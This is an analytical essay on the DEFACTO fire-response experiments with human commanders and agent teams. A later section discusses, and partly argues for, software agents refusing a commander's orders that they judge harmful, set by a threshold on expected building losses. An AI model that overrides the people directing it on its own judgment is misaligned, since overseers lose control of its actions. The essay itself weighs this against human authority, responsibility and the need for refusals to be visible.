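Experimenters can compare only the order of the strategies and the shape of the curves with the results in the simulated city, because the formulas' units are not buildings. In their report of April 2005, Schurr and colleagues described it as crucial that AG_H should rise steadily with the number of engines while EQ_H stayed constant. Under those conditions, the formulas make a testable prediction that adding engines can raise a team's score or leave it almost unchanged, but can never lower it, even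 if the commander is slow or has very limited attention. If a volunteer saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four, and the difference was not due to chance, then either at least one of the assumptions about the commander would have to be wrong or something that the formulas leave out would have to be causing the fall.

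## Volunteers who commanded the fire engines

The researchers expected a commander to help because of earlier experiments with teams of robots, software agents and people, published in 2003. Scerri, Schurr and Tambe worked on both that project and DEFACTO, so in 2005 they were partly revising their own view.

### An earlier fire chief

Scerri, Johnson and colleagues described the project in *Getting Robots, Agents and People to Cooperate* in 2002, when its first trials were under way. They planned to combine a simulated city with a real building. Agents would drive simulated fire trucks around the RoboCup Rescue city to find and fight fires, while a person acted as fire chief. If a fire trapped civilians, the team could send a real robot and a paramedic to search the physical building. The robot could lead people to safety, and the paramedic could talk to the injured through the robot's microphone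 and speaker.

In the simpler 2002 trials, one fire chief worked with up to ten trucks, without the robot and paramedic that were added later. The chief helped assign trucks and prioritize fires. A sample plan called for three to six trucks at each fire, so ten trucks could cover at most three fires at once.

A simple rule in the plan might assign a job to the nearest capable team member, who could then pass it to someone better placed. If many jobs needed reassigning at once, the proxies could hand the whole batch to one member, such as a command centre. A person in that role would mostly deal with assignments that the rest of the team had not managed well. This arrangement resembles the later A_T H strategy.

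Scerri and colleagues wanted people to help make coordination decisions because they thought people reasoned far better than proxies and had information that proxies lacked. For example, a firefighter might be unable to fight a particular fire for a reason that nobody had programmed into her proxy. But they also warned that people miss things, and that someone who does a job well when fresh may do it poorly when tired or stressed.

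In their summary of the 2003 experiments, the researchers said the results supported the hypothesis that people's coordination skills can help a team. Two years later, Schurr and colleagues attributed a much stronger conclusion to the same work, that human involvement is always beneficial, and presented the DEFACTO results as evidence against that conclusion.

A commander who helps a team of four engines and harms a team of ten would refute only the stronger claim. Schurr and colleagues' own formulas had already allowed for such a commander.

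### Nine hours of fires

Three volunteers took part in the DEFACTO experiments. Schurr and colleagues do not say who the volunteers were or whether any of them had worked as a firefighter. Each spent two hours getting used to the system and then commanded the engines in 27 runs of 15 minutes, about nine hours in total.

The volunteers commanded teams of four, six and ten engines under three strategies, and repeated each combination three times. Under H, every fire goes to the commander; under AH, only those that one agent cannot take at once; and under A_T H, only those that the whole team cannot assign. For comparison, the researchers ran the fully autonomous A_T strategy with each team size. Each point in their charts is the average number of buildings saved in three runs.

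Every run started with the same fires and building damage, so no strategy was tested on an easier disaster. Each volunteer also used all three strategies, so a strategy couldn't seem better just because more capable people happened to use it.

The three-dimensional display was off during these runs. Schurr and colleagues tested it separately on 20 people who knew the University of Southern California campus. They took an average of 29.3 seconds to find a particular building in a screenshot with the flat map and 17.1 seconds with the three-dimensional view. The same people then assigned engines to two burning buildings shown on the flat map, and 90 percent changed their assignments after seeing the same scene in the three-dimensional view.

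These results suggest that people found the display's information useful. The results don't show that the new assignments were better, because nobody ran the simulation to see how many buildings each set of orders would have saved. Everyone also saw the flat map first, so some people may have changed their minds only because they had a second chance to think.

In the main experiment, the display might have improved the volunteers' orders or slowed the volunteers down by giving them one more thing to look at.

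### Better with four engines, worse with ten

With four engines, the autonomous team saved 50 buildings, and teams with a volunteer in command generally saved more. Under AH, however, volunteer 3 did only somewhat better than the autonomous team. The figure of 50 is the only count that Schurr and colleagues give in their text.

With ten engines, the autonomous team saved more buildings than volunteers 1 and 3 did under any of the three strategies. Volunteer 2 matched or beat the autonomous team under at least one strategy.

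For volunteers 2 and 3, scores under AH and A_T H were lower with six engines than with four, but recovered with ten. The autonomous team improved with each increase in size.

| Volunteer | Four engines | Change from four to six engines | Ten engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strategies with a commander ahead of A_T | No fall reported | A_T ahead of every strategy with a commander |
| 2 | Strategies with a commander ahead of A_T | AH and A_T H fell | A_T not ahead of every strategy with a commander |
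| 3 | Strategies with a commander ahead of A_T | AH and A_T H fell | A_T ahead of every strategy with a commander |

The experiments produced two separate findings. With ten engines, the teams commanded by two of the three volunteers did worse than a team of the same size with no commander. Under the same commander, teams of six engines did worse than teams of four, but this disadvantage shrank or disappeared when the team grew to ten. Together, these findings do not support a general rule that people do steadily worse as they get more engines.

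The formulas had predicted something like the result with ten engines, but not the fall at six.

Schurr and colleagues concluded that human involvement caused the fall, since the autonomous team had continued to improve. The comparison rules out some other explanations. For example, if the two extra engines had got in the way of the first four, the autonomous team should have done worse too.

But A_T H differs from A_T both in having a person and in never returning a fire from the commander's list to the agents. A team could lose buildings because of the commander's poor orders or because of this rule, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Researchers could test the rule by having a program answer from the same list, with the same delays as a person. If the program's team also did worse with six engines than with four, the rule would be a likely cause.

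The ranking of the three strategies also varied. With four engines, A_T H did better than H for every volunteer, which agrees with the formulas. But AH sometimes did better than A_T H, which surprised the researchers. AH may have done better because A_T H leaves the commander with a shorter list of harder fires.

No strategy was best for every volunteer and every team size. In their report for the CREATE research centre, Schurr and colleagues also took the results as a sign that DEFACTO could create a challenging environment for incident commanders.

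### Three people and one set of fires

Schurr and colleagues called the experiments "preliminary" in the abstract of the CREATE report. But later in the report they described their results as more extensive than those of 2003, whose conclusions they considered preliminary.

The evidence is thin by the usual standards of experiments on people. Schurr and colleagues report no significance tests, which estimate how easily chance could have produced a difference. Each average in their charts comes from three runs, but the charts don't show how much those runs varied.

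Suppose a volunteer saves 100, 120 and 170 buildings in three runs with four engines, and 90, 110 and 145 in three runs with six. The averages are 130 and 115, so a chart would show 15 fewer buildings saved with six engines. But the four-engine runs differ by as much as 70 buildings, so three more runs with each team size might easily reverse the result.

The number of falls is also inconclusive. Three volunteers each used AH and A_T H, giving six comparisons between four and six engines, and the score fell in four of them. If the extra engines had made no difference and each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least four of the six would have fallen about one time in three. But this calculation ignores the size of the falls, and Schurr and colleagues described a sharp drop. It also ignores that more engines ought to help, which makes any fall harder to attribute to chance.

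Schurr and colleagues defended their conclusions by pointing out that the effects appeared across several users, runs and strategies. This is somewhat reassuring, but the four falls came from only two people. If volunteer 2 had a peculiar habit when commanding six engines, it would probably have affected the scores under both AH and A_T H. The results from the second strategy would then be further evidence about the same person, but very little evidence of how common the problem is.

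The identical starting fires made the strategies easier to compare, but they also let the volunteers learn from practice. After a dozen runs, a person might well know which fires spread fastest and where to send the first engines. The agents didn't improve with practice, because their rule for passing tokens works the same way in every run.

The volunteers' practice makes the comparison with the autonomous team more convincing. A real commander can't fight the same fire 27 times. If volunteers with that practice still saved fewer buildings than the agents with ten engines, someone facing the fires for the first time would probably have done no better.

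Practice could have skewed the comparison between four and six engines in either direction. A volunteer who commanded six engines first and four last might have done better with four just because of the experience gained in between. Fatigue could have had the opposite effect, since nine hours of trials left plenty of time for the tiredness that Scerri and colleagues had warned about in 2002. Schurr and colleagues do not say in what order the volunteers did the runs, so it is hard to judge how serious either problem was.

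Using a single set of starting fires also limits how far the results apply to other disasters. The researchers do not say whether the volunteers used the Kobe map or the campus map, and a commander who hurt the team on one map might have helped it on the other.

The teams were also small. Schurr and colleagues described DEFACTO as a large-scale prototype, but their largest team had ten engines, while the standard simulator could run 30. Because they tried only three team sizes, the charts can't show the size at which the autonomous team overtook the commander. For volunteers 1 and 3, it could have been anywhere from five to ten engines. There is also no reason to think six is special, since the lowest scores might have come with five, seven or eight engines if anyone had tried them.

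How much these weaknesses matter depends on the claim. One reliable counterexample is enough to refute the idea that human involvement always helps, and the results with ten engines are a fairly good one. Two volunteers did worse than the agents under all three strategies, despite having practised on the same fires. The claim that a person may do worse with more engines has weaker support, because the drops in performance could partly reflect chance or the order of the runs. Three volunteers are far too few to show how often either happens.

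Schurr and colleagues suggested that their results might help researchers who work with robot teams recognise that people can harm a team's performance. This is sound advice as a warning to include an autonomous baseline, but researchers would need experiments with robots to show that people have the same effect on robot teams.

### Choosing a strategy in advance

If a commander helps in some situations and does harm in others, the natural remedy is to let the team choose its strategy to suit the situation. Schurr and colleagues wrote in the CREATE report that their results showed a need for this flexibility. In *The Future of Disaster Response*, they went further and said that DEFACTO's flexible strategies alleviated both problems they had found.

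The experiments support the first statement much better than the second. In every run described in these two publications, the researchers fixed the strategy in advance instead of letting the team choose.

A_T H is flexible in a weaker sense even without such a choice. It involves the commander only when the agents need help, so the commander's share of the decisions changes with the circumstances. The improvement over H with four engines suggests that this was useful. But A_T H was also one of the two strategies whose scores fell with six engines, and with ten engines it scored lower than the autonomous team for two volunteers. Since it had these problems too, it is unlikely to solve them.

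Someone could also pick the best strategy for each volunteer and team size after seeing the results. This could never do worse than A_T, which is one of the options. It would show how much perfect choices might help, but it would exaggerate the benefit, because the highest of four averages is often high partly by luck when each depends on only three runs. More importantly, a team in a real fire has to choose before it knows the scores.

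To do that, Schurr and colleagues proposed estimating each person's EQ_H from runs under H with about four engines.

The three volunteers provided enough data for a small trial of this method, since all of them had commanded four engines under H and later commanded ten. The researchers could have used the four-engine scores to predict which volunteers would still be useful in the larger team and then checked the prediction, but they don't report doing so.

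A simple pass mark would probably have failed to show which volunteers to leave out. Schurr and colleagues state that, with four engines, the strategies with a commander did better than A_T. If that includes H, all three volunteers would have passed, yet two of them should have been left out of the team of ten. Only the size of each person's lead could have distinguished volunteer 2 from the other two. Even a correct prediction would have been weak evidence, since a random guess would be right one time in three.

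The method works less well with six engines. It measures EQ_H once, in a small team, and holds it constant as the team grows. On that assumption, volunteers 2 and 3 should have done at least as well with six engines as with four. Their scores fell instead, which a team relying on the estimate would not have foreseen.

It would also choose only once, before the disaster began, whereas DEFACTO's designers wanted a team that changes how much it involves the commander as events develop. An estimate of a person's skill can't show when the commander has just become overloaded. To detect that, the agents would have to monitor something during the disaster, such as how long fires stay on the list.

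To test the prediction tools from the 2005 journal article by Schurr and colleagues, researchers would have to let the tools choose a strategy and then count the buildings. The researchers could recruit new volunteers, measure each one with four engines and commit to a strategy for the larger teams. The volunteers would then face new fires, so that practice during the measurement would not improve their later scores.

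The tools would need to beat a much simpler rule, as well as A_T and A_T H used all the time. That rule is to involve the commander when there are four engines and leave the commander out when there are ten. It requires no measurement of anyone's skill, and it would have been right in five of the six cases reported in 2005, all except volunteer 2 with ten engines.

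## Why six fire engines sometimes did worse than four

In *The Future of Disaster Response*, Schurr and colleagues on the DEFACTO project left the drop in performance at six engines for future work to explain. By the time of their April 2005 CREATE report, they had searched the volunteers' orders for a cause. They concluded that the volunteers' decisions had become worse, but did not explain why.

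The researchers began looking for the cause in their formulas, which calculate a commander's contribution as AG_H, the number of engines the commander can use, times EQ_H, the quality of the commander's decisions. They expected AG_H to rise with team size and EQ_H to stay constant, so they reasoned that if the score fell, one of the two must be responsible. That follows only if the formulas include everything that affects the score, but they have no term for an order that undoes an agent's work.

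### How many engines the volunteers could use

To estimate AG_H, Schurr and colleagues counted allocations, which are decisions to send a particular engine to a particular fire. They compared each volunteer's total with the number the autonomous team made per engine:

AG_H = volunteer's allocations ÷ (A_T's allocations ÷ number of engines)

If six autonomous engines make 240 allocations, or 40 each, then a volunteer who makes 120 allocations with six engines counts as using three of them effectively.

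The estimates were about the same with six engines as with four, which was already a problem for the formulas because they needed a steady rise. A commander who can use three engines out of six should do roughly as well as one who can use three out of four, so the estimates could explain a score that levelled off but not the sharp drop observed. The researchers therefore turned to EQ_H.

They may have dismissed AG_H too soon, because the estimate counts every order whether or not it helped. A volunteer who sends an engine to the right fire at the first attempt adds one allocation, while one who redirects the same engine twice before it arrives anywhere adds three. If an agent abandons the fire that the volunteer chose and the volunteer repeats the order, the estimate rises even though the engine has achieved nothing. A constant estimate could therefore hide a fall in the number of engines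 actually putting out fires.

The method also assumes that the autonomous team uses all its engines effectively, so A_T gets a perfect result by definition, even if some of its engines spent the run driving back and forth.

### Orders given with each team size

Schurr and colleagues found that the volunteers made about as many decisions with six engines as with four, so the number of decisions does not seem to explain why the decisions were worse with six.

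| Volunteer | Strategy | Four engines | Six engines | Ten engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 91 | 92 | 154 |
| 1 | AH | 118 | 128 | 132 |
| 1 | A_T H | 104 | 83 | 64 |
| 2 | H | 138 | 129 | 180 |
| 2 | AH | 146 | 144 | 72 |
| 2 | A_T H | 109 | 120 | 38 |
| 3 | H | 117 | 132 | 152 |
| 3 | AH | 133 | 136 | 97 |
| 3 | A_T H | 116 | 58 | 57 |

Volunteers 2 and 3 scored lower with six engines than with four under both AH and A_T H. In three of those four cases, the number of orders barely changed or went up, as the researchers said. In the fourth, volunteer 3's orders under A_T H halved from 116 with four engines to 58 with six, so a shortage of orders may have caused that fall in score.

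Volunteer 3 may have given fewer orders with six engines because there were fewer decisions to make, not because the volunteer neglected the fires. Under A_T H, a commander can assign engines only to fires that the agents have given up, and the two extra engines may have let the agents handle more fires themselves. With ten engines, the same volunteer gave 57 orders, about as many as with six, yet the team's performance recovered. Volunteer 1's orders under A_T H fell by a fifth from four engines to six, and the researchers report no fall in that volunteer's score. To tell whether volunteer 3 neglected fires or had few to assign, the researchers would have needed to record how many fires were awaiting a decision and how long each had waited.

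Limited attention didn't impose a fixed limit on how many orders a person could give in 15 minutes. Under H, where the commander makes every allocation, Volunteer 1 gave 91 orders with four engines, 92 with six and 154 with ten. The other two volunteers also gave more orders with ten engines than with six. Something else must have kept the totals nearly level between four and six engines.

### Fewer engines at each fire

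In the simulator, a fire is more likely to go out, and goes out sooner, when more engines fight it together. Schurr and colleagues therefore judged the volunteers' allocations by the average number of engines sent to each fire. Under AH and A_T H, that average was markedly lower with six engines than with four. They concluded that EQ_H had fallen, though they had assumed it would stay constant.

Suppose it takes three engines to put out a fire before it spreads. A commander with four engines can send three to one fire and save the buildings around it. A commander with six engines could put out two fires this way, but might instead send two engines to each of three fires and put out none of them before they spread.

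This fits the lower scores better than a shortage of orders does, but it is weaker evidence about why the engines were spread so thinly. The charts show the average number of engines sent to each fire for AH and A_T H, but not for the autonomous team. If the autonomous team also sent fewer engines to each fire when it grew from four to six, yet saved more buildings, the average would be a poor indicator of quality.

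Cause and effect could also run the other way. If the fires spread for some other reason, the six engines would have more fires to cover and the average would fall. The agents also assign engines under both strategies, so an average that includes their choices measures the whole team's decisions, not only the volunteer's. A volunteer could allocate engines sensibly and still end up with too few at a fire because the agents had moved some of them.

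### One engine and two fires

Human orders and agents' choices may also have interfered with each other, a possibility that Schurr and colleagues do not discuss in the CREATE report. A task conflict occurs when an agent switches tasks because a human order replaced its own choice, or because its own choice replaced a human order.

In a hypothetical example, an engine stands midway between two fires, three minutes' drive from each. Its agent chooses the eastern fire. After two minutes on the road, the commander orders it to the western one, so it turns round. Two minutes later it is back where it started, and its agent chooses the eastern fire again. The engine arrives there seven minutes after it first set out. It would have reached one of the fires in three minutes if either the agent or the commander had made all the decisions, so the two conflicts wasted four minutes.

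If the commander and the agent kept overruling each other every two minutes, the engine would never reach either fire. This could happen even if neither made a bad choice. The fires may be equally important, in which case sending the engine to either one would be better than switching between them.

If other engines are waiting for help at the eastern fire, the detour can waste their work too. Such detours would also explain how a volunteer could give as many orders as before while too few engines reached the fires.

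The CREATE report contains no count of task conflicts, so any evidence for interference has to come from the scores and the orders.

The results for the different strategies give this explanation some support. The researchers reported the fall in performance at six engines for AH and A_T H, the two strategies in which both the volunteer and the agents choose fires. Under H the volunteer makes every decision, so orders can't conflict with the agents' own choices. If six engines had simply been too many for a person to follow, performance should have fallen most under H.

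### Orders for each engine

The order counts support this explanation less well. The next table shows the number of orders per engine, rounded to whole numbers, for the four cases in which scores fell at six engines.

| Volunteer | Strategy | Four engines | Six engines | Ten engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AH | 37 | 24 | 7 |
| 2 | A_T H | 27 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | AH | 33 | 23 | 10 |
| 3 | A_T H | 29 | 10 | 6 |

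Each engine received fewer orders in the team of six than in the team of four, so it should have had more time to work undisturbed. Interference can explain the drop in performance only if a larger share of the orders clashed with the agents' choices, or if each clash did more damage. Both are possible, but the totals don't show whether either happened.

The recovery with ten engines is easier to explain, because Volunteer 2 gave them only 38 orders under A_T H, less than a third as many as with six. Most engines could therefore work undisturbed most of the time. On this reading, the team recovered because the volunteer intervened less, not because the volunteer and the agents had learned to work together.

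A count of volunteer 3's conflicts would be particularly useful. If there were more conflicts with six engines than with four under A_T H, even though the orders halved, interference would be a much more convincing cause of that fall. Otherwise, the researchers would need another explanation.

Even a rise in conflicts could be partly a result of the team doing badly, because the commander and the agents have more reasons to change their decisions when fires get out of control. A direct test would keep each engine on its task until it reached its fire, under A_T as well as under AH and A_T H. If performance then no longer fell with six engines, the changes of task were probably causing the fall.

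### Whether the volunteers lacked information

The volunteers commanded from a flat map, so they may have given poor orders because they could not see what the engines faced on the ground. The separate display test by Schurr and colleagues gives this explanation some support. People found a building faster with the three-dimensional view, and most changed their engine allocations after seeing that view.

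The view saved them about 12 seconds, which could matter to a busy commander. Volunteer 2 gave 120 orders under A_T H with six engines. If those were spread over three runs, that is an average of one every 22.5 seconds. But the test measured how fast people could recognise a campus building in a picture. The view might save much less time for a commander, whose task is to take a fire from a list and find it marked on a map.

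The changed allocations are also ambiguous, since even accurate new information can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a tall library and a low laboratory are both on fire, and a commander looking at the map sends two engines to each. The library looks much more alarming in the three-dimensional view, so the commander moves one engine there from the laboratory. But the laboratory stands next to a row of houses, and its fire spreads to them because one engine is not enough to contain it.

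Another problem with using poor information to explain the fall is that the three-dimensional view was off with four, six and ten engines alike. A constant handicap could make a commander worse than the agents at every team size, but it doesn't explain why the same commander did worse with six engines than with four. To explain the fall, the missing information would have to matter more as the team grew, perhaps because the commander had more to keep track of. Ten engines should then have been worse still, unless the volunteers did less harm because they gave fewer orders, as volunteers 2 and 3 did under AH and A_T H. Repeating the comparison between four and six engines with the three-dimensional view switched on would help settle this.

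Poor information could also have increased interference, since a commander who can't see why an agent has chosen a fire is more likely to overrule the agent. By 2008, Schurr and colleagues were treating differences between the human's and the agents' understanding of the world as a source of inconsistent decisions.

### Fixed strategies as a danger

In a chapter of *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* (Barley, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2009), the DEFACTO researchers treated these problems as a matter of safety. The journal article by Schurr, Marecki and colleagues (2005) had offered tools to predict performance. In the chapter, the researchers presented such tools as a way to predict the dangers of a fixed strategy, and warned that rigid strategies could put a rescue at risk.

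The drop in performance at six engines lends some support to that warning. A fire department that found A_T H worked with four engines and then sent two more could run into serious trouble if the team could not switch to another strategy.

But the volume containing the chapter collects research from 2004 to 2006, the same period as the experiments, so the chapter does not count as later confirmation of the 2005 results.

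Any tool that relied on the formulas in *The Future of Disaster Response* would also miss this danger, because those formulas predict that extra engines never lower the score. If interference caused the fall, the simplest fix would be to subtract a penalty for each conflict, as the formulas already do for each unfinished fire. But a team choosing its strategy in advance would have to predict the number of conflicts. A rule that conflicts always increase with the number of engines could explain the fall at six engines, but not the recovery at ten.

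## Agents that question a commander's order

If the commander's orders sometimes undo the agents' work, one remedy is to let an agent refuse an order that would harm the team. In *Asimovian Multiagents*, Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2006) looked for a principled way to do this. They wanted to guarantee how agents would behave in teams with people, after unexpected failures in such teams, including the drop in buildings saved in 2005.

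The agents' rules come from the first two of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which he set out in a science fiction story published in March 1942. Under the first law, a robot must not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. A fire engine's agent therefore obeys by default, and its only ground for refusing an order is harm to a person. Asimov's laws don't define harm or specify how they apply to a team or what an agent should do when it lacks information. The paper addresses all three problems.

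### One order, several engines

Asimov wrote his laws for one robot and one person. In a team, when a commander sends a fire engine to a new job, most of the harm can occur at the fire it leaves. An agent that compared only its own old and new jobs would miss this harm, so it also needs to know which teammates are relying on it.

Refusals can also do damage if agents decide on them individually. Suppose a warehouse and a school are burning, each fire needs three engines, and the commander orders all three engines from the warehouse to the school. The team saves the school if all three obey, or the warehouse if all three refuse. But if two obey and the third refuses because its agent can see flames about to reach the next building, the team loses both the school and the warehouse. The agents should therefore decide as a team whether to refuse, as they do for every decision under A_T.

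Some orders are harmful only in combination. Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"* gives the example of a robot that would stab a chef if it picked up a knife and walked forward. The robot can prevent this by standing still or by leaving the knife where it is. Similarly, a commander might call two fire engines away from a fire that needs at least one of them. Either order would be harmless by itself, so the agent that receives the later order has to know about the earlier one.

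### What counts as harm

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, had already asked how to define the rich but informal idea of harm exactly, and how an agent could avoid harm without an impractical amount of computation. They also asked how an agent should weigh harm against its goals, and when it should stop a person from harming herself. They feared that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe.

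*Asimovian Multiagents* applies Asimov's laws of robotics differently in each of its two example domains. This suggests that designers have to work out what harm means for each kind of job.

Physical injury, the literal meaning of "harm" in Asimov's first law, would be a poor test in firefighting. A crew that enters a burning building is in danger, and the people inside are in danger if the crew stays out. Since the law covers both causing harm and allowing it, an agent could break it by helping the crew go in or by keeping the crew out. A critique of Asimov's laws on the website Robohub also argues that robots cannot always avoid human injury. It adds that letting a competent adult risk a minor injury can respect that person's decision, though the danger in a burning building is far greater.

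DEFACTO's engines had no human crews and its score counted only buildings, so the obvious substitute for injury is the loss of buildings. Let L be the number of buildings the team can expect to lose by following the order instead of the agent's own choice. A simple rule would be

refuse the order if L > d

where d is the largest loss the agent will tolerate for the sake of obedience.

The value of d determines how much authority the commander has. If d is zero, the agent refuses any order that it expects to make the outcome worse. The commander can still point out a good option that the agent has overlooked, but can never overrule its judgement. If d is very large, the agent obeys every order.

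A higher score when agents can refuse orders would not show that they can recognise a bad order. In the 2005 teams of ten that did worse than A_T, the agents could probably have raised the score by refusing every order, good or bad. To test whether agents recognise bad orders, researchers could compare them with a team that refuses the same number of orders at random. They would also need the usual A_T baseline.

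### When the agent is uncertain

*Asimovian Multiagents* pays particular attention to uncertainty because neither people nor agents have perfect information about the world. It argues that agents must detect and overcome their own uncertainty while still following the laws. An invented example shows why an agent should not simply act on its first estimate.

A commander orders an engine to leave its fire and protect a shed. If the shed is only a shed, obeying will cost the team two buildings. But there may be fuel stored behind it, where the agent cannot see, and then obeying will save 12. Before the order arrives, the agent puts the chance of fuel at 10 percent. On that estimate, going to the shed is worth

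0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.6 buildings

so the agent should refuse.

However, the order is itself evidence, because the commander may have had a reason for it. Suppose the commander would give this order 90 percent of the time if there were fuel and 20 percent of the time if there were none. The probability of fuel, now that the order has come, is

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

and obeying is worth

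1/3 × 12 − 2/3 × 2 = 2.7 buildings

The agent should now obey, although it has seen nothing new. If the commander were just as likely to give the order without fuel as with it, the probability would stay at 10 percent and the agent should refuse. The right response therefore depends on how well informed the commander is. The team would have to estimate this, much as it would have to estimate EQ_H to choose a strategy.

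The agent could also find out more before it acts, perhaps by asking the agent of another engine near the shed what is there. With a reliable report, the engine would go only if there was fuel, which is worth 1/3 × 12 = 4 buildings. That is 1.3 more than obeying at once, so the check is worthwhile as long as the delay loses fewer than 1.3 buildings.

An agent that cannot remove the uncertainty can offer only a limited guarantee, because a rule that is fairly safe for each order may still be unsafe over the whole disaster. Suppose the agent carries out an order only when the chance of harm is at most 5 percent. If a commander gives 50 orders in a run and each independently carries the full 5 percent risk, the chance that none of them does harm is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent.

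### Four houses and a substation

The argument for letting agents refuse rests on four premises:

- The agent has local information that the commander lacks.
- The order would lower the team's score.
- The agent can recognise that it would.
- The score captures what the commander wants.

All four conditions hold when a commander sends an engine down a road that rubble has blocked. The agent can see the rubble, the engine will never reach the fire, and the agent can work this out. The commander wanted the fire put out and would withdraw the order if he could see the road. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* warns about machines that take commands too literally or ignore the consequences, and an engine that drove up to the rubble and waited there would do both.

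Suppose the commander orders a fire engine to leave four burning houses and protect an electrical substation that supplies a hospital. The engine can save either the houses or the substation. The simulator does not model electricity supply, so it counts the substation as one building and leaves out the hospital's need for power.

The agent can see how far the fire in the houses has spread. But the order depends on where the hospital gets its electricity, which nobody can see from the street.

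The order would certainly lower the score, since the team would save one building instead of four. The agent can recognise this by counting. A harmful order would normally be harder to recognise, because the agent would have to predict how several fires will spread and what the other engines will do.

The score does not capture what the commander wants. He is deliberately giving up three buildings to keep the hospital running. Better sensors and more accurate forecasts would not help the agent here, because they would only increase its confidence that the order lowers the score and make it more likely to refuse.

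Adjusting d does not solve the problem either. Suppose the team would lose one building if the agent drove to the blocked road and three if it protected the substation. With d at 2, the agent carries out the useless order and refuses the deliberate one. It refuses the useless order only if d is below 1, and then it refuses both. The size of the loss is a poor way to tell a mistake from a sacrifice, because people sometimes accept a large loss for a good reason and cause a small one by accident.

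Designers could give the substation more points, but they would have to think of every such case before the disaster. It seems safer to let an agent refuse an order only when it has checked that the order cannot achieve its immediate purpose, for example because the road is blocked or the fire is already out. An agent that merely disagrees about which building matters more would have to obey. Agents would therefore still follow some bad orders, including many of those that spread the engines too thinly. Deciding which refusals to allow would also take work, and Scientific American concedes that telling robots how, when and why to disobey is much harder than it sounds.

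### Who is responsible for a refusal

In 2009, Robin Murphy, a roboticist who works on rescue robots, and David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, objected to using Asimov's laws as a framework for real robots. They argued that the laws treat the robot as responsible for safety. Legally, a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever built it, instructed it or failed to stop it. Laws addressed to the robot don't cover those people.

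They also doubted that robots could follow such laws. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a blog post about the article, Murphy recalled a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the first law because it avoided people. The robot was actually avoiding heat, which people give off. She considered the laws a literary device, meant to create problems for a story. Her fieldwork had convinced her that the mismatch between rescue robots and the people using them limited performance more than the robots' movement, communications or sensors did. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods criticized the prevailing cultural view of robots as "anti-people, pro-robot".

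Murphy and Woods proposed three replacement laws. First, people may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Second, a robot must respond to people as their roles require. Third, it must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand control smoothly to others.

This objection targets the weakest part of the rule for refusing orders. If an engine refuses to protect the substation and the hospital loses power, it makes little sense to hold the agent responsible. People chose to count buildings, set d, and decided the system was ready for use. The commander may also have to answer for the result, although the engine did not follow his order.

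The best defense of the 2006 paper is that it uses the laws as a software specification, which leaves legal responsibility with people. A fire department could approve a list of permitted refusals as it approves equipment. The paper also addresses some of the practical gaps Murphy and Woods criticized, since it starts from the need to define harm concretely and to act on imperfect information.

Murphy and Woods's laws also allow a robot to refuse some orders. It may ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds his authority to have a superior confirm the order. They also accept that when the reaction time is very short, a pilot may be unable to override some commands from software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits. They want the system's designers to decide in advance who controls what and how control changes hands.

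When an agent refuses an order, it takes back a decision that the commander thought he had made. If the display doesn't show him that a fire engine has refused to go to a substation, he will plan the next orders as though it were on its way. He needs to know at once that it has refused and why, and he needs a way to insist. Murphy and Woods recommended that robots carry recorders like those in aircraft. For a fire engine, a record of each refused order and the agent's reason would let investigators find out whether the agent had caught a mistake or overruled a decision that belonged to the commander.

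## How long to argue with the commander before a deadline

Whether an agent refuses or obeys an order it disagrees with, the team may lose the benefit of what the other side knows. If there is time, the agent and the commander can discuss the order before the engine moves, which would also avoid some task conflicts. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe designed a planner, RIAACT (Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time), to work out whether there is time. They published a short version in 2008 and an extended one in 2009. An inconsistency is a disagreement in which one side expects the other's decision to be worse for the team.

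The design reflects the researchers' later explanation for the buildings lost in 2005, that the agents had better local information. Schurr and colleagues criticized earlier planners for assuming that human decisions were always right. If the explanation is correct, the commander can learn something he needs to know from an agent's objection, but the fires keep burning while they argue.

### Plans that depend on the time left

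RIAACT treats each team decision as a Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing a series of actions whose results are uncertain. The model has four parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the team can be in;
- a set of actions;
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- the reward R(s, a, s′) for making that move.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and not on how the team got there. A policy gives an action for every state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, and to find it, a program calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow:

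V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

This basic model fixes the length of each action. A semi-Markov process lets the lengths vary at random, but its policy still depends only on the state, so it gives the same action with one second left as with a minute. This makes the policy a poor way to decide whether there is time for a discussion.

Boyan and Littman, in *Exact Solutions to Time-Dependent MDPs*, made time part of the state. Their policy for a commuter stuck in heavy traffic depends on the time. Driving to the railway station is best if a train is leaving soon, but not if it leaves too soon for the commuter to catch it.

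With a deadline t seconds away, the value of a state becomes

V(s, t) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ∫ p(u) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′, t − u)] du

where p(u) is the probability density of the action taking u seconds, and the integral runs from 0 to t. An action that would take longer than t therefore contributes nothing. An action that takes u seconds leaves t − u seconds for everything that follows.

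This formula comes from *A Fast Analytical Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Real-Valued Resources*, by Marecki, Koenig and Tambe, which illustrates it with a Mars rover. The rover can collect rocks from three sites, worth 4, 2 and 1 points, or return to base for 6 points, which ends its work. Each trip takes one time unit on average. The rover should go straight to base if it has less than about 0.8 units left, and otherwise visit the first site on the way.

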